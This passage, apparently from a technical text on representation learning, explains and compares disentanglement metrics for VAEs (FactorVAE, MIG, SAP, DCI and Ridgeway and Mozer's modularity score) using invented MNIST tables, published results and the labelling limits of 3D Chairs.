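Kim and Mnih's replacement keeps the idea of fixing a factor but drops the trained linear classifier:

1. Measure how much each latent variable varies over the whole collection, or a large random sample of it, and drop any that the model doesn't use.
2. Choose a factor $k$ and a value for it, and draw a batch of $L$ images that all have this value, with the other factors random.
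3. Encode the batch and compute each latent variable's variance within it, divided by its variance over the collection.
4. Record which latent variable has the smallest ratio. This is one vote linking that latent variable to factor $k$.
5. Repeat, and count the votes in a table, where $V_{jk}$ is the number of votes that link latent variable $j$ to factor $k$.

Each latent variable $j$ is then assigned the factor for which it has the most votes, $C(j) = \arg\max_k V_{jk}$. The score is the proportion of batches for which this rule gives the correct factor.

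The division in step 3 is necessary because latent variables can have different scales. Without it, a variable that ranges only from −0.1 to 0.1 would have the smallest variance in almost every batch. Discrete latent variables, such as InfoGAN's ten-way code, have no ordinary variance, so Kim and Mnih instead use half the proportion of pairs in the batch whose values differ.

This answers the objections fairly directly. The rule is computed from the votes without any training, and an evaluation with 800 votes from batches of 100 images took a few seconds. A missing factor also lowers the score. If the model has no latent variable for height, the variables for slant and width both vary as usual when height is fixed, and which of them varies least is random. With 200 batches per factor, each variable gets 200 votes for its own factor and about 100 for height. The rule therefore never predicts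 height, and the score is 400/600, or 0.67, where the BetaVAE score was 1. By the same reasoning, the β-VAE that ignored rotation would score about 0.75.

Published scores don't all use the same settings. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, released a widely used implementation with batches of 64, 10,000 votes to set the rule and 5,000 to test it. It drops latent variables whose variance is below 0.05. *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) uses batches of 200, with 800 votes for the rule and 800 for the test. Separate test votes matter because a majority rule is more accurate on the votes used to set it than on new ones. With four factors, 800 votes and ten latent variables that are pure noise, the rule would get about 31% of the votes used to set it right, and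 25% of new ones. Some recent papers still report the score, and one of them, *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026), also computes it on held-out batches.

The two scores agree only partly, with a correlation of 0.40 across Kim and Mnih's models on dSprites. But Locatello and colleagues trained over 14,000 models on eight datasets and found that these two scores agreed particularly well compared with other pairs.

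### A worked vote table

This invented MNIST example uses 200 batches for each of four factors. For simplicity, it uses the same votes to set the rule and to test it.

| Varied least | Slant fixed | Width fixed | Height fixed | Brightness fixed | Rule names | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 190 | 0 | 0 | 0 | slant | 190 |
| $z_2$ | 10 | 150 | 120 | 0 | width | 150 |
| $z_3$ | 0 | 50 | 80 | 20 | height | 80 |
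| $z_4$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 180 | brightness | 180 |

The rule is right for 600 of the 800 batches, so the score is 0.75, compared with 0.25 by chance. Its accuracy is 95% for slant, 90% for brightness and 75% for width, but only 40% for height. When height was fixed, the latent variable that varied least was usually $z_2$, which the rule assigns to width, so it classifies these batches as width more often than as height.

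The score of 0.75 shows little about how well the model separates width from height. If the two were indistinguishable, each with 150 votes for $z_2$ and 50 for $z_3$, the rule would still get 200 of their 400 batches right, and the score would be 570/800, or 0.71. In the table above, the rule gets only 30 more batches right. A model with a quite different fault, one that captured slant, width and brightness perfectly but ignored height, would also score 0.75.

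Carbonneau and colleagues recommend reporting disentanglement separately for each factor, for similar reasons. This requires no extra measurements with the FactorVAE score, because computing the score already produces the vote table. They also suggest rescaling the score so that chance becomes 0, which here gives $(0.75 - 0.25)/(1 - 0.25) = 0.67$.

### What the smallest variance leaves out

A vote records which latent variable varied least, but not how little it varied. In a perfectly disentangled model the smallest ratio is zero. A perfect score doesn't require this, so a badly entangled model can also get one.

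Suppose slant $s$ and width $w$ are independent with equal variance, and that $z_1 = s$ and $z_2 = s + w$. Fixing slant reduces the variance of $z_1$ to zero and halves that of $z_2$, so $z_1$ gets the vote. Fixing width leaves the variance of $z_1$ unchanged and again halves that of $z_2$, so $z_2$ gets the vote. With large enough batches the score is 1, even though $z_2$ depends on slant as much as on width.

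Sepliarskaia and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which all three latent variables are similar mixtures of three independent, normally distributed factors:

$$\begin{aligned} z_1 &= 0.5f_1 + 0.4f_2 + 0.5f_3\\ z_2 &= 0.4f_1 + 0.5f_2 + 0.5f_3\\ z_3 &= 0.4f_1 + 0.4f_2 + 0.6f_3 \end{aligned}$$

The variance of $z_1$ is $0.25 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.66$. Fixing $f_1$ removes 0.25 of this and leaves 62%. The same calculation gives the rest of the table:

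| Fixed factor | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ | Varies least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 62% | 76% | 76% | $z_1$ |
| $f_2$ | 76% | 62% | 76% | $z_2$ |
| $f_3$ | 62% | 62% | 47% | $z_3$ |

When one factor is held fixed, no latent variable stays nearly constant, but a different one varies least for each factor. With batches of 128, Sepliarskaia and colleagues measured a score of 1.

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen et al., 2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect better of this kind of test. It splits disentanglement into two properties. For an encoder, consistency means that a factor's latent variable stays constant whenever the factor does, and restrictiveness means that changing only that factor changes no other latent variable. For a single factor, neither property implies the other. In the example with $s$ and $s+w$, slant is consistent but not restricted,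 because changing it also changes $z_2$. However, the paper proves that if every factor is consistent, every factor is also restricted, and the model is fully disentangled. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores both test consistency, so testing all the factors should be enough. But the proof requires exact consistency, with zero variance, and a model can score well with much less.

The score also does not penalize redundancy, where several latent variables encode the same factor. *Relevance Factor VAE* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2019; a different Kim) reports that a plain VAE, a β-VAE and a FactorVAE all scored 100% on a set of rendered faces with four factors, although they used eight, six and seven latent variables respectively. Extra copies do not lower the score because the majority rule can assign any number of latent variables to one factor. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space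 in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) uses both scores and adds another based on correlations, after finding that some labels were occasionally encoded in more than one latent variable. Whether the failure to penalize redundancy is a fault depends on whether disentanglement should include compactness. For example, a model that encodes a chair's azimuth as a sine and a cosine is not penalized for using two latent variables.

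Both scores also fail to detect information that exists only in a combination of latent variables. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) gives the example of a yes-or-no factor that has its own latent variable but is also true exactly when two other yes-or-no latent variables differ. When the factor is fixed, each of those two can still take either value, so neither seems related to it.

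It is therefore hard to say which property these scores measure. *L-VAE* (2025) uses both to quantify modularity, the property their inventors meant them to measure. But when Carbonneau and colleagues tested them on constructed representations, they concluded that neither reliably measures modularity, compactness or explicitness. They also found that both scores are well calibrated, with perfect representations at the top and pure noise near the bottom, and that moderate noise has little effect on them. A low FactorVAE score is thus fairly good evidence of a fault in the representation, though the fault may be a missing factor rather than a mixed one, while a high score is much weaker evidence that the representation has no faults.

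Kim and colleagues propose the opposite experiment. They vary one factor, keep all the others fixed, and give the vote to the latent variable that varies most. On the ovals in dSprites, a plain VAE scored 97% on the FactorVAE score but only 53% on this one. The lower figure is more believable, since the model also did poorly on Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score (0.42 or 0.32, depending on the predictor). But the new test needs images that are identical in every factor except one. Carbonneau and colleagues found that 20,000 samples were too few for this test when there were eight factors, each divided into ten levels.

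### Holding a factor fixed in chairs and digits

Kim and Mnih acknowledge that their score requires images with one factor fixed, which a dataset may not contain if it lacks some combinations of factors. They also say the score is unsuitable for factors that depend on each other. dSprites has neither problem because it contains every combination of its factors exactly once.

3D Chairs meets the requirement for viewing direction. Each chair model was rendered from the same viewpoints, so azimuth can stay fixed while the model varies. In the full collection, each azimuth has 1,393 models at two elevations, or 2,786 images, which is plenty for a batch. We only need to know that the images share an angle, not which angle it is. Shu and colleagues make the same point about shared factors in their own encoder test.

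Azimuth can't be the only factor on the list, because with one possible answer the classifier is always right and any model scores 100%. Elevation and the identity of the chair can be added, since there are 62 images of each chair. But identity is a poor factor because fixing it also fixes the seat width, the leg style and every other property of the chair. The latent variables for these properties then all stay constant, and the rule assigns them all to identity. Higgins and colleagues saw a plain VAE change chair width and leg style together in its traversals, and a score based on azimuth, elevation and identity could not detect that.

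MNIST does not provide the same handwriting at a chosen slant, so researchers can only measure the slant of real digits, as Morpho-MNIST does, and group digits with similar values. Each group has to be narrow enough to keep slant nearly constant but large enough to fill a batch. Carbonneau and colleagues know of no established procedure for balancing these two requirements.

The larger problem, which narrow groups don't solve, is that attributes correlated with slant also vary less within a group. If an attribute is linearly related to slant with correlation $r$, fixing slant leaves $1 - r^2$ of the attribute's variance, which is 64% for a correlation of 0.6 and 19% for 0.9. A latent variable that encodes such an attribute can then receive votes for slant without encoding slant.

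Even a weak association with the fixed factor can be enough for a latent variable to receive the vote, because the vote ignores how small the smallest variance is. Measured slant depends partly on the digit class, so digits of similar slant are a slightly less varied mix of classes. Suppose a model has no slant variable, and fixing slant reduces the variance of a class-related latent variable by 10%. If the values are normally distributed, this variable will vary less than one unaffected latent variable in about 70% of batches of 100 digits and about 95% of batches of 1,000. Larger batches therefore make the spurious link between this variable and slant look stronger, although they normally make a measurement more trustworthy.

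Five attributes with ten levels each have 100,000 combinations, but MNIST has only 70,000 digits, so a researcher could not choose digits that cover every combination of the other attributes within each slant group. Coarser levels would help, but slant would then vary more within its group. Digits with added rotations or thickness changes are more promising, since the researcher can fix the added change directly.

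Reversing the experiment avoids having to find real digits that match in slant and differ in everything else. Shu and colleagues also define consistency for generators. A generator is consistent if fixing one latent variable and drawing the others at random keeps the corresponding factor constant across the generated images. Their definition assumes a perfect way to read factors off an image, and for MNIST the Morpho-MNIST measurements could serve as an approximate one. However, thickness and height would still be linked, so fixing a thickness variable would also reduce the variation in height.

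## Scores computed from a table of latent variables and factors

The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores need batches of images that share one factor, which are not readily available for MNIST. The four scores in this section work with any random sample of images, as long as the researcher knows or can measure every factor, as Morpho-MNIST does for digits. Each score starts from a table with a row for every factor and a column for every latent variable. Each entry measures how closely a factor and a latent variable are related, and a formula turns the table into a single number. Locatello and colleagues treat filling the table and summarising it as separate steps, and they scored their models with every combination of methods for the two steps.

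Here is an invented table of mutual information, in nats, for an MNIST model with four latent variables. Each factor's values fall into five equally full bins, so its entropy is $\ln 5$, or 1.609 nats, and no entry can exceed that.

| Factor | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ | $z_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slant | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Width | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Height | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
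| Brightness | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

$z_1$ encodes slant and little else. $z_2$ encodes width, with some height mixed in. $z_3$ encodes brightness along with some width and height, and $z_4$ also encodes brightness, with less of the other factors mixed in. No latent variable has height as its main factor.

### MIG and SAP: the lead of the best latent variable

Chen and colleagues, the group behind the β-TCVAE, introduced MIG in the same paper. It divides the lead of the best latent variable for factor $v_k$, written $z_{j^{(k)}}$, by that factor's entropy and averages over all $K$ factors:

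$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j^{(k)}};v_k) - \max_{j\neq j^{(k)}} I(z_j;v_k)\Big)$$

| Factor | Largest | Runner-up | Gap | Gap ÷ 1.609 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slant | 1.20 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.68 |
| Width | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Height | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Brightness | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The average, taken before rounding, is 0.29. Without the subtraction it would be 0.50. Chen and colleagues chose the gap to catch two faults that the largest value alone would miss. The latent variables may be rotated mixtures of the factors, in which case several of them will be moderately informative about each factor. Or several latent variables may encode the same factor, which is unnecessary if one already encodes it reliably.

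Both faults concern how many latent variables carry a factor, so MIG measures compactness, not modularity. For example, a single latent variable could have 25 levels, one for each combination of five slants and five widths. With bins fine enough to separate the levels, it would have the full 1.609 nats of information about each factor. If the other latent variables carried no information, MIG would be 1, even though one variable encoded both factors.

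A low gap is also ambiguous. Height and brightness have almost the same gap in the table above, but the best latent variable for height has only a quarter of the possible information about it, while two latent variables each have over 40% of the information about brightness. Readers need the table itself to distinguish these cases.

SAP uses the same kind of gap but fills the table with prediction accuracy. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, define it as follows:

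1. For a continuous factor, fit a straight line that predicts it from one latent variable. The table entry is $R^2$, the share of the factor's variance that the line explains.
2. For a categorical factor, find the thresholds on the latent variable that best separate the categories. The entry is the balanced accuracy, which is the accuracy averaged over categories.
3. Set the entry to 0 for any latent variable that hardly varies.
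4. For each factor, subtract the second-highest entry from the highest, and average these gaps over the factors.

A table of mutual information doesn't determine SAP, because $R^2$, like partial correlation, misses nonlinear relationships. Treating every pair as jointly normal gives a rough conversion, $R^2 = 1 - e^{-2I}$. The four gaps are then 0.73, 0.38, 0.05 and 0.05, and SAP is 0.30, close to the MIG of 0.29.

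Categorical factors lower the maximum SAP score. A latent variable unrelated to a yes-or-no factor still has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so the gap for that factor is at most about 0.5, even in a perfect model, unless all latent variables except the top-scoring one are inactive and get a 0. The corresponding limit for the ten digit classes is 0.9. SAP scores for different lists of factors are therefore not on the same scale.

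Kumar and colleagues proposed SAP because they found that the BetaVAE score often did not match latent traversals. On dSprites, their own model DIP-VAE-I, a VAE that penalises correlation between latent variables, had a BetaVAE score of 98.7%, compared with 95.7% for a β-VAE with β = 60. But the β-VAE was better disentangled in the traversals, and it also had the higher SAP score, 0.55 compared with 0.19 for DIP-VAE-I. The same β-VAE rendered every shape as a hazy blob, so a high SAP score is not evidence that a model generates usable images.

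"Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations" warns that a high SAP doesn't rule out one latent variable encoding several factors. It also warns that a low SAP doesn't rule out good disentanglement, because two latent variables might both encode the same factor and nothing else. For the second case, it suggests grouping correlated latent variables and computing the gap between groups. Both warnings apply to MIG as well.

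### How to bin the latent values

Chen and colleagues present MIG as a measure that needs no classifier and isn't biased by settings. Their version uses the full distribution the encoder outputs for each image and makes a complete pass through the dataset. The version most people run, from Locatello and colleagues, does have a setting, the number of bins. It takes only the encoder's mean for each of 10,000 images, sorts the values of each latent variable into 20 bins and counts how often each bin occurs with each factor value.

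Too few bins hide information, because different factor values fall into the same bin. Too many create it. When two variables are unrelated, chance patterns in the counts still produce a positive estimate, which averages about

$$\frac{(B_v-1)(B_z-1)}{2N}$$

nats for $B_v$ factor bins, $B_z$ latent bins and $N$ images. With five and 20 bins this is 0.004 nats for 10,000 images, but 0.05 for 760 images. A table from such a small sample could contain all the 0.05s above without any real relationship behind them.

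The width of the bins matters too. Ridgeway and Mozer use 20 bins of equal width. If a latent variable follows a normal distribution and its values run from −4 to 4, the two central bins hold 31% of the images and the outermost bins hold almost none. Twenty bins with equal numbers of images would hold 5% each and separate the common values better. A paper that reports MIG should therefore state the number and type of bins, and whether it used the encoder's mean or a random draw.

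### DCI: importance in a prediction

In Eastwood and Williams's DCI framework, the researcher trains one predictor per factor, which uses all the latent variables together. The table entry $R_{jk}$ is the importance of latent variable $j$ in predicting factor $k$. Disentanglement, their name for modularity, comes from the columns. Each column is divided by its total to give shares $P_{jk}$, and the score for latent variable $j$ is

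$$D_j = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} P_{jk}\log_K P_{jk}$$

The sum is the negative of the entropy of the shares. With a logarithm to base $K$, the entropy is 0 when a latent variable matters for only one factor and 1 when it matters equally for all. The overall score is an average of the $D_j$, weighted by each latent variable's share of the total importance in the table, so a dead latent variable has almost no influence on it.

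Completeness, or compactness, is calculated the same way along the rows, with the number of latent variables as the base of the logarithm. Informativeness, or explicitness, is the prediction error. Of the four methods here, only DCI measures all three properties, and it reports them separately.

The researcher has to choose the predictor. Eastwood and Williams tried two:

- Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. The importance of a latent variable is the size of its weight, after standardising all inputs and targets.
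- A random forest averages many decision trees. The importance of a latent variable depends on how much the trees use it to split the data.

They chose the lasso penalty and tree depth that gave the lowest error on separate validation images. Later users often replace the forest with gradient-boosted trees, as Locatello and colleagues did. Each of these trees is trained to correct the errors of the trees before it.

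This choice can change the result considerably. Eastwood and Williams scored their models on images of a teapot with five factors:

| Model | Disentanglement, lasso | Disentanglement, forest | Prediction error, lasso | Prediction error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Plain VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

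On the same representations, the β-VAE scored slightly below the plain VAE on disentanglement with lasso and slightly above it with the random forest. Their order on prediction error also reversed. A DCI score is therefore hard to use unless the predictor is named. Eastwood and Williams prefer nonlinear predictors because models may encode a factor such as an angle nonlinearly, across several latent variables.

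A mutual information table contains no predictor, so it can't give a true DCI score. But the entropy formulas work on any table of non-negative numbers, and Locatello and colleagues applied the disentanglement formula to mutual information. For the invented model, the column scores are 0.60, 0.31, 0.16 and 0.54, with a weighted average of 0.39. The row scores are 0.60 for slant, 0.34 for width, 0.24 for height and 0.33 for brightness, with an average of 0.37. A real predictor would probably give higher scores, since splitting on $z_1$ adds little to a tree's prediction of brightness when $z_3$ and $z_4$ are available.

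Explicitness can't be computed from the table because it depends on all the latent variables together. For example, $z_3$ and $z_4$ together may have little more than 0.75 nats of information about brightness if they are nearly copies, but could have all 1.609 nats if they complement each other.

### The modularity score

Ridgeway and Mozer also start from mutual information but compare each column with an ideal. In the ideal column, the largest entry stays as it is and all the others are zero. For latent variable $j$, with largest entry $\theta_j$ and $K$ factors, the score is

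$$1 - \frac{\sum_{k\neq k^*} I(z_j;v_k)^2}{\theta_j^2\,(K-1)}$$

where $k^*$ is the factor with the largest entry. The modularity score is the plain average over the latent variables.

For $z_3$, the largest entry is 0.65 and the others are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.35. Their squares add up to 0.215, and dividing by $3 \times 0.65^2$ gives 0.17, so $z_3$ scores $1 - 0.17 = 0.83$. The scores for the other columns are 0.997 for $z_1$, 0.93 for $z_2$ and 0.996 for $z_4$. The average of all four is 0.94.

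The score of 0.83 for $z_3$ seems high, as its entries for width and height add up to 0.65, the same as its entry for brightness. One reason is that the entries are squared, so an entry half as large as the maximum adds only a quarter as much to the penalty as one equal to the maximum. The other is that dividing by $K-1$ spreads the penalty over all the other factors. A latent variable that encodes two factors equally well scores $1 - 1/(K-1)$, which is 0 with two factors, 0.67 with four and 0.89 with ten. When there are many factors, a model may therefore have a modularity score of 0.9 even if every latent variable mixes two of them.

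Ridgeway and Mozer warn that modularity doesn't show whether the model has encoded every factor, so they pair it with an explicitness score. They train a logistic regression on all the latent variables to recognise each value of each factor, then average the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In their tests on images of video game characters, raising β in a β-VAE increased modularity but reduced explicitness, a trade-off that a single combined score could have hidden.

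### Why the same model scores 0.29 and 0.94

MIG compares the entries in each row, and the modularity score compares those in each column. Brightness shows the difference best. The top two entries in its row, 0.75 and 0.65, are close, so the gap is nearly zero. The modularity score is almost perfect for $z_4$, which encodes brightness and hardly anything else. It is somewhat lower for $z_3$, but only because $z_3$ also contains information about width and height. The modularity score does not penalize encoding brightness in two latent variables.

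Deleting $z_4$ removes the model's cleanest brightness variable, but the gap for brightness grows from 0.10 to 0.60 nats, and MIG rises from 0.29 to 0.37. The modularity score falls from 0.94 to 0.92. Someone tuning the model by MIG would therefore have a reason to remove $z_4$.

The row score for slant and the column score for $z_1$ are both high. The variable $z_2$ clearly has the most information about width, but $z_3$ also has some, which reduces the gap for width. $z_2$ also has 0.40 nats of information about height, which reduces its column score only to 0.93.

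The model captures height worst, but neither average makes that obvious. If the model lost height completely, every entry in the height row would be zero, yet MIG would fall only from 0.29 to 0.28. The modularity score would rise to 0.98, because $z_2$ and $z_3$ would each mix one fewer factor. DCI's disentanglement score has a similar weakness. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that this score can be perfect even when a representation has lost nine of ten factors.

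It would be a mistake to put the whole disagreement down to rows and columns, however. MIG-sup, which Carbonneau and colleagues include in their review, also works down the columns. It takes the gap between the two factors that each latent variable is most informative about:

| Score | Direction | Intended property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | rows | compactness | 0.29 |
| Completeness formula from DCI | rows | compactness | 0.37 |
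| MIG-sup | columns | modularity | 0.40 |
| Disentanglement formula from DCI | columns | modularity | 0.39 |
| Modularity score | columns | modularity | 0.94 |

Three formulas for the same property give 0.39, 0.40 and 0.94 on the same table. So most of the gap between 0.29 and 0.94 comes from the modularity score's lenient formula, and little comes from the difference between compactness and modularity.

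The formulas also differ in how they treat weak relationships. If the 0.05s are only estimation error, a researcher might subtract 0.05 from every entry. This leaves MIG and MIG-sup unchanged, because each gap stays the same. The modularity score rises from 0.94 to 0.95. The score from the disentanglement formula rises from 0.39 to 0.61, because the subtraction removes several small shares that added a lot of entropy. None of these scores is a percentage of perfect disentanglement, and a 0.6 on one is not necessarily worse than a 0.9 on another.

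### Tests on constructed representations

Nobody knows the correct score for a trained model beforehand. Carbonneau and colleagues therefore computed latent variables directly from invented factor values, without images or models. This let them degrade one property at a time and see how the scores changed. Most of their tests used eight factors with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they repeated their noise test with 100 seeds.

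The first test added noise to a perfect representation until only noise was left. Most scores were perfect at the start and near zero at the end, as they should be, but DCI with lasso still gave pure noise more than 0.3 for both modularity and compactness. Lasso sets some weights to exactly zero, so the few that remain by chance look like clean one-to-one links. Scores based on mutual information, including MIG, fell quickly under moderate noise because it moves latent values into neighbouring bins. DCI was much less sensitive to noise.

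The modularity score was too high in most of the experiments, which Carbonneau and colleagues attribute to the division by the largest entry. A latent variable that is pure noise has zero true mutual information with every factor, but the estimates are small positive numbers that differ by chance. Dividing by the largest makes those differences look meaningful. With four factors of five values each, 20 equally full bins and 10,000 images, such a latent variable scores about a third on average.

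Gap-based scores are zero for the equal mixtures of two factors that had received misleadingly high BetaVAE scores, and would also be zero if every latent variable blended all eight factors. DCI distinguishes these cases. When importance is divided equally between two of eight factors, the entropy is $\log_8 2 = 1/3$ and the DCI score is 0.67. The score is zero only when all eight factors matter equally.

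The reviewers then kept modularity perfect and encoded each factor in more than one latent variable. The table gives a selection of the results:

| How each factor is encoded | DCI compactness, forest | DCI compactness, lasso | SAP | MIG | Modularity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine and cosine of an angle | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Two copies | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Four copies | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

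MIG and SAP give the same score to two copies of a latent variable as to four, because they use only the two highest-scoring variables for each factor. Lasso needs only one copy to predict a factor and sets the weights of the others to zero, so the compactness score is perfect. Only the random forest gives scores in the expected order.

The sine and cosine row matters for 3D Chairs, where viewing direction is an angle. This encoding is sensible, but its MIG is zero. Its SAP is 0.6, but a SAP score for azimuth depends on which direction someone chose to call 0°. When angles run from 0° to 360°, a linear fit on the sine explains $6/\pi^2$, or 61%, of their variance, while a linear fit on the cosine explains none. If 0° were moved by 45°, each would explain 30%, and SAP would be zero for the same representation.

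A further test made the relationship between each factor and its latent variable steeply curved. Nothing else changed, so every score should have stayed perfect. SAP and explicitness measured with lasso fell because they fit straight lines. MIG and other scores that use equal-width bins fell because most values ended up in the middle bins. DCI with a random forest was hardly affected.

Finally, they measured only some of the eight factors encoded in a perfect representation. This is normal with MNIST, where a model must also encode details that no list of attributes includes. Most scores did not change. The modularity score and MIG-sup fell because both average over all the latent variables, including those that encode unmeasured factors. DCI gives those latent variables little weight, and they don't affect MIG because it uses only the two highest values in each row.

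| Score | Choices the user makes | Properties it measured reliably in the review |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | number and kind of bins; mean or random draw | compactness |
| SAP | regression or classification; threshold for inactive latent variables | compactness, explicitness |
| DCI with lasso | strength of the penalty | modularity, explicitness |
| DCI with random forest | number and depth of trees; definition of importance | all three |
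| Modularity score | number and kind of bins | none |

Carbonneau and colleagues conclude that DCI with a random forest is the best choice overall. However, it was by far the slowest score they tested, and it needs more images than the simpler scores. The trees also need careful tuning by cross-validation, because overfitting makes explicitness look too high and modularity and compactness look too low. Even with 10,000 samples, Carbonneau and colleagues expect the scores to be off by about 0.03, so a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 in a results table is very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

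The explicitness score converts the forest's mean squared error to a scale from 0 to 1 with the formula $1 - 6 \times \text{error}$. A score of 0 corresponds to an error of 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers between 0 and 1. This baseline is lenient, because a predictor that always answers 0.5 has an error of 1/12 on an evenly spread factor and so scores 0.5. Scores for such a factor are therefore better compared with 0.5 than with 0.

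They also advise measuring each property separately, and computing every score several times and reporting the spread. They would put modularity before compactness if the properties conflict. Requiring compactness is only fair if each factor is a single number, and many interesting factors aren't. Lighting, for example, has a direction, a colour and an intensity.

None of this advice helps if a model has separated the factors but along rotated axes. All the scores are then low, although a single rotation would align the latent variables with the factors. Eastwood and Williams note that the correct rotation can't be determined from the data for some factors, such as normally distributed ones with equal spread that enter the images linearly. In that case, they consider only informativeness a valid measure.

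### How recent papers use the scores

Many recent papers report several of these scores together. *L-VAE*, a 2025 paper on a VAE that learns the weights of the terms in its training objective, uses six scores to cover all three properties, with implementations from Carbonneau and colleagues. It measures compactness with SAP and MIG, explicitness with a score like Ridgeway and Mozer's, and modularity with the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores. The sixth, the interventional robustness score, measures how far a factor's latent variables move when other factors change.

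The results illustrate why one number isn't enough. On MPI3D, a collection of photographs of a robot arm, a model called σ-VAE had the best explicitness of the six models (0.48) and the worst MIG (0.03). It reconstructed the images best and kept the most usable information about the factors, but spread each factor over several latent variables. On dSprites, L-VAE led on the FactorVAE score with 0.77, while ControlVAE, with 0.71 there, led on MIG and SAP. The paper itself acknowledges that the six scores don't order the methods consistently. It also chose the settings of every model by the BetaVAE score, which gives that score more influence than its single column in the results suggests. (How far scores agree across many trained models is a matter for the comparison of VAEs and GANs.)

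Other papers report different combinations of these scores. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning (2026)* reports the FactorVAE score, MIG and the disentanglement part of DCI. For DCI, it trains boosted trees on 10,000 images and tests them on 5,000. *LatentVerse (2026)*, a toolkit for representations that combine several kinds of data, reports DCI, MIG, SAP and total correlation, which needs no factor values. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic (2025)* adapts DCI to sequences such as video. It measures modularity for whole groups of latent variables, to avoid penalising a factor that needs more than one number.

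Papers don't always calculate a score of the same name in the same way. For SAP, Kumar and colleagues fit a straight line to continuous factors, while Locatello and colleagues train a linear classifier for every factor. *Structural Equation-VAE (2025)*, which deals with tables of data instead of images, describes SAP as a comparison between the best single latent variable and a model that uses all of them. If two latent variables each copy a factor perfectly, SAP is zero under the original definition, but under this one the best copy does as well as the full set, which is the ideal result. The paper also swaps disentanglement and completeness in its description of DCI. Figures from two papers are safer to compare after reading the formulas or, better, the code.

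The scores have also been used on video. *GDLAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies three of them to a latent action model, a network that infers the action that took place between two consecutive frames. The model was trained on videos of robots and of people handling objects, and it outputs four groups of 32 latent variables. The factors are the seven numbers that describe the robot's real action, six for the movement of its hand and one for its gripper.

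| Model | Modularity score | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDLAM | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| MVP-LAM, the best of five earlier models | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

These scores are computed using the recorded actions of 5,000 robot movements, just as a score on MNIST uses measured slant. Yang and colleagues call the scores "label-free", but that term applies only to the training. The paper is otherwise a good example of reporting because it states its settings in full: 20 bins with equal numbers of samples, and 500 boosted trees with a maximum depth of six.

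Part of GDLAM's lead in modularity may come from having four groups. Yang and colleagues pool the mutual information within each group before computing the score, and they count the entire output of each earlier model as one group. A single group that encodes all seven factors equally well scores 0, however neatly its individual latent variables divide the factors. Four groups that divide the seven factors without overlap and encode them equally well score 0.875. GDLAM also has a large lead on MIG, which is more convincing because its formula compares individual latent variables.

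## Scoring models on 3D Chairs, where most factors have no labels

On MNIST, researchers can measure factors such as slant or width from the pixels. The labels in 3D Chairs give only the azimuth, the elevation and an identity number for the chair model. Papers that use 3D Chairs mostly report other properties, such as chair width or leg style, and their evidence is latent traversals.

### What the labels cover

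The table lists the labels alongside the properties reported for two models, the β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues and the β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues.

| Property | Label in 3D Chairs | Reported for β-VAE | Reported for β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azimuth | 31 values | yes | yes |
| Elevation | 2 values | no | no |
| Chair model | 1,393 values | no | no |
| Width or size | none | yes | yes |
| Leg style | none | yes | yes |
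| Backrest | none | yes | yes |
| Material | none | no | yes |
| Leg rotation on swivel chairs | none | no | yes |

Of the six properties reported for the β-TCVAE, only azimuth can be tested with labels. Elevation is also labelled, but neither paper lists a latent variable for it on chairs. The two elevations are only 10° apart, and Higgins and colleagues warn that a high β can lose factors that change the pixels only slightly. If a researcher averaged MIG over azimuth and elevation, half the score would depend on a factor the model may have ignored.

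The identity number is no better for MIG than it was for the FactorVAE score. Suppose an ideal model has five independent latent variables for style, each with four equally common values. Each variable holds $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, of the 7.24 nats of information in the identity number. All five hold the same amount, so the gap between the top two is zero.

Without labels, even the names of the factors are uncertain. Higgins and colleagues describe a latent variable for chair width, while Chen and colleagues say the β-VAE learned "size" and the backrest. Width and size are different properties, and a model could separate them or mix them.

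The three-dimensional models that Aubry and colleagues rendered the images from could supply some of the missing labels. A program could measure each chair's proportions. A person would have to label leg style, but at one minute per chair, all 1,393 would take about 23 hours.

### Azimuth is a circle

If one latent variable encodes a chair's full rotation, its value has to jump from one end of its range to the other between two almost identical views. Encoders are continuous functions, so they can only approximate this jump. A model may instead use one variable for part of the rotation and other variables for the remaining angles, or it may encode the angle as a sine and a cosine, which places the views on a ring.

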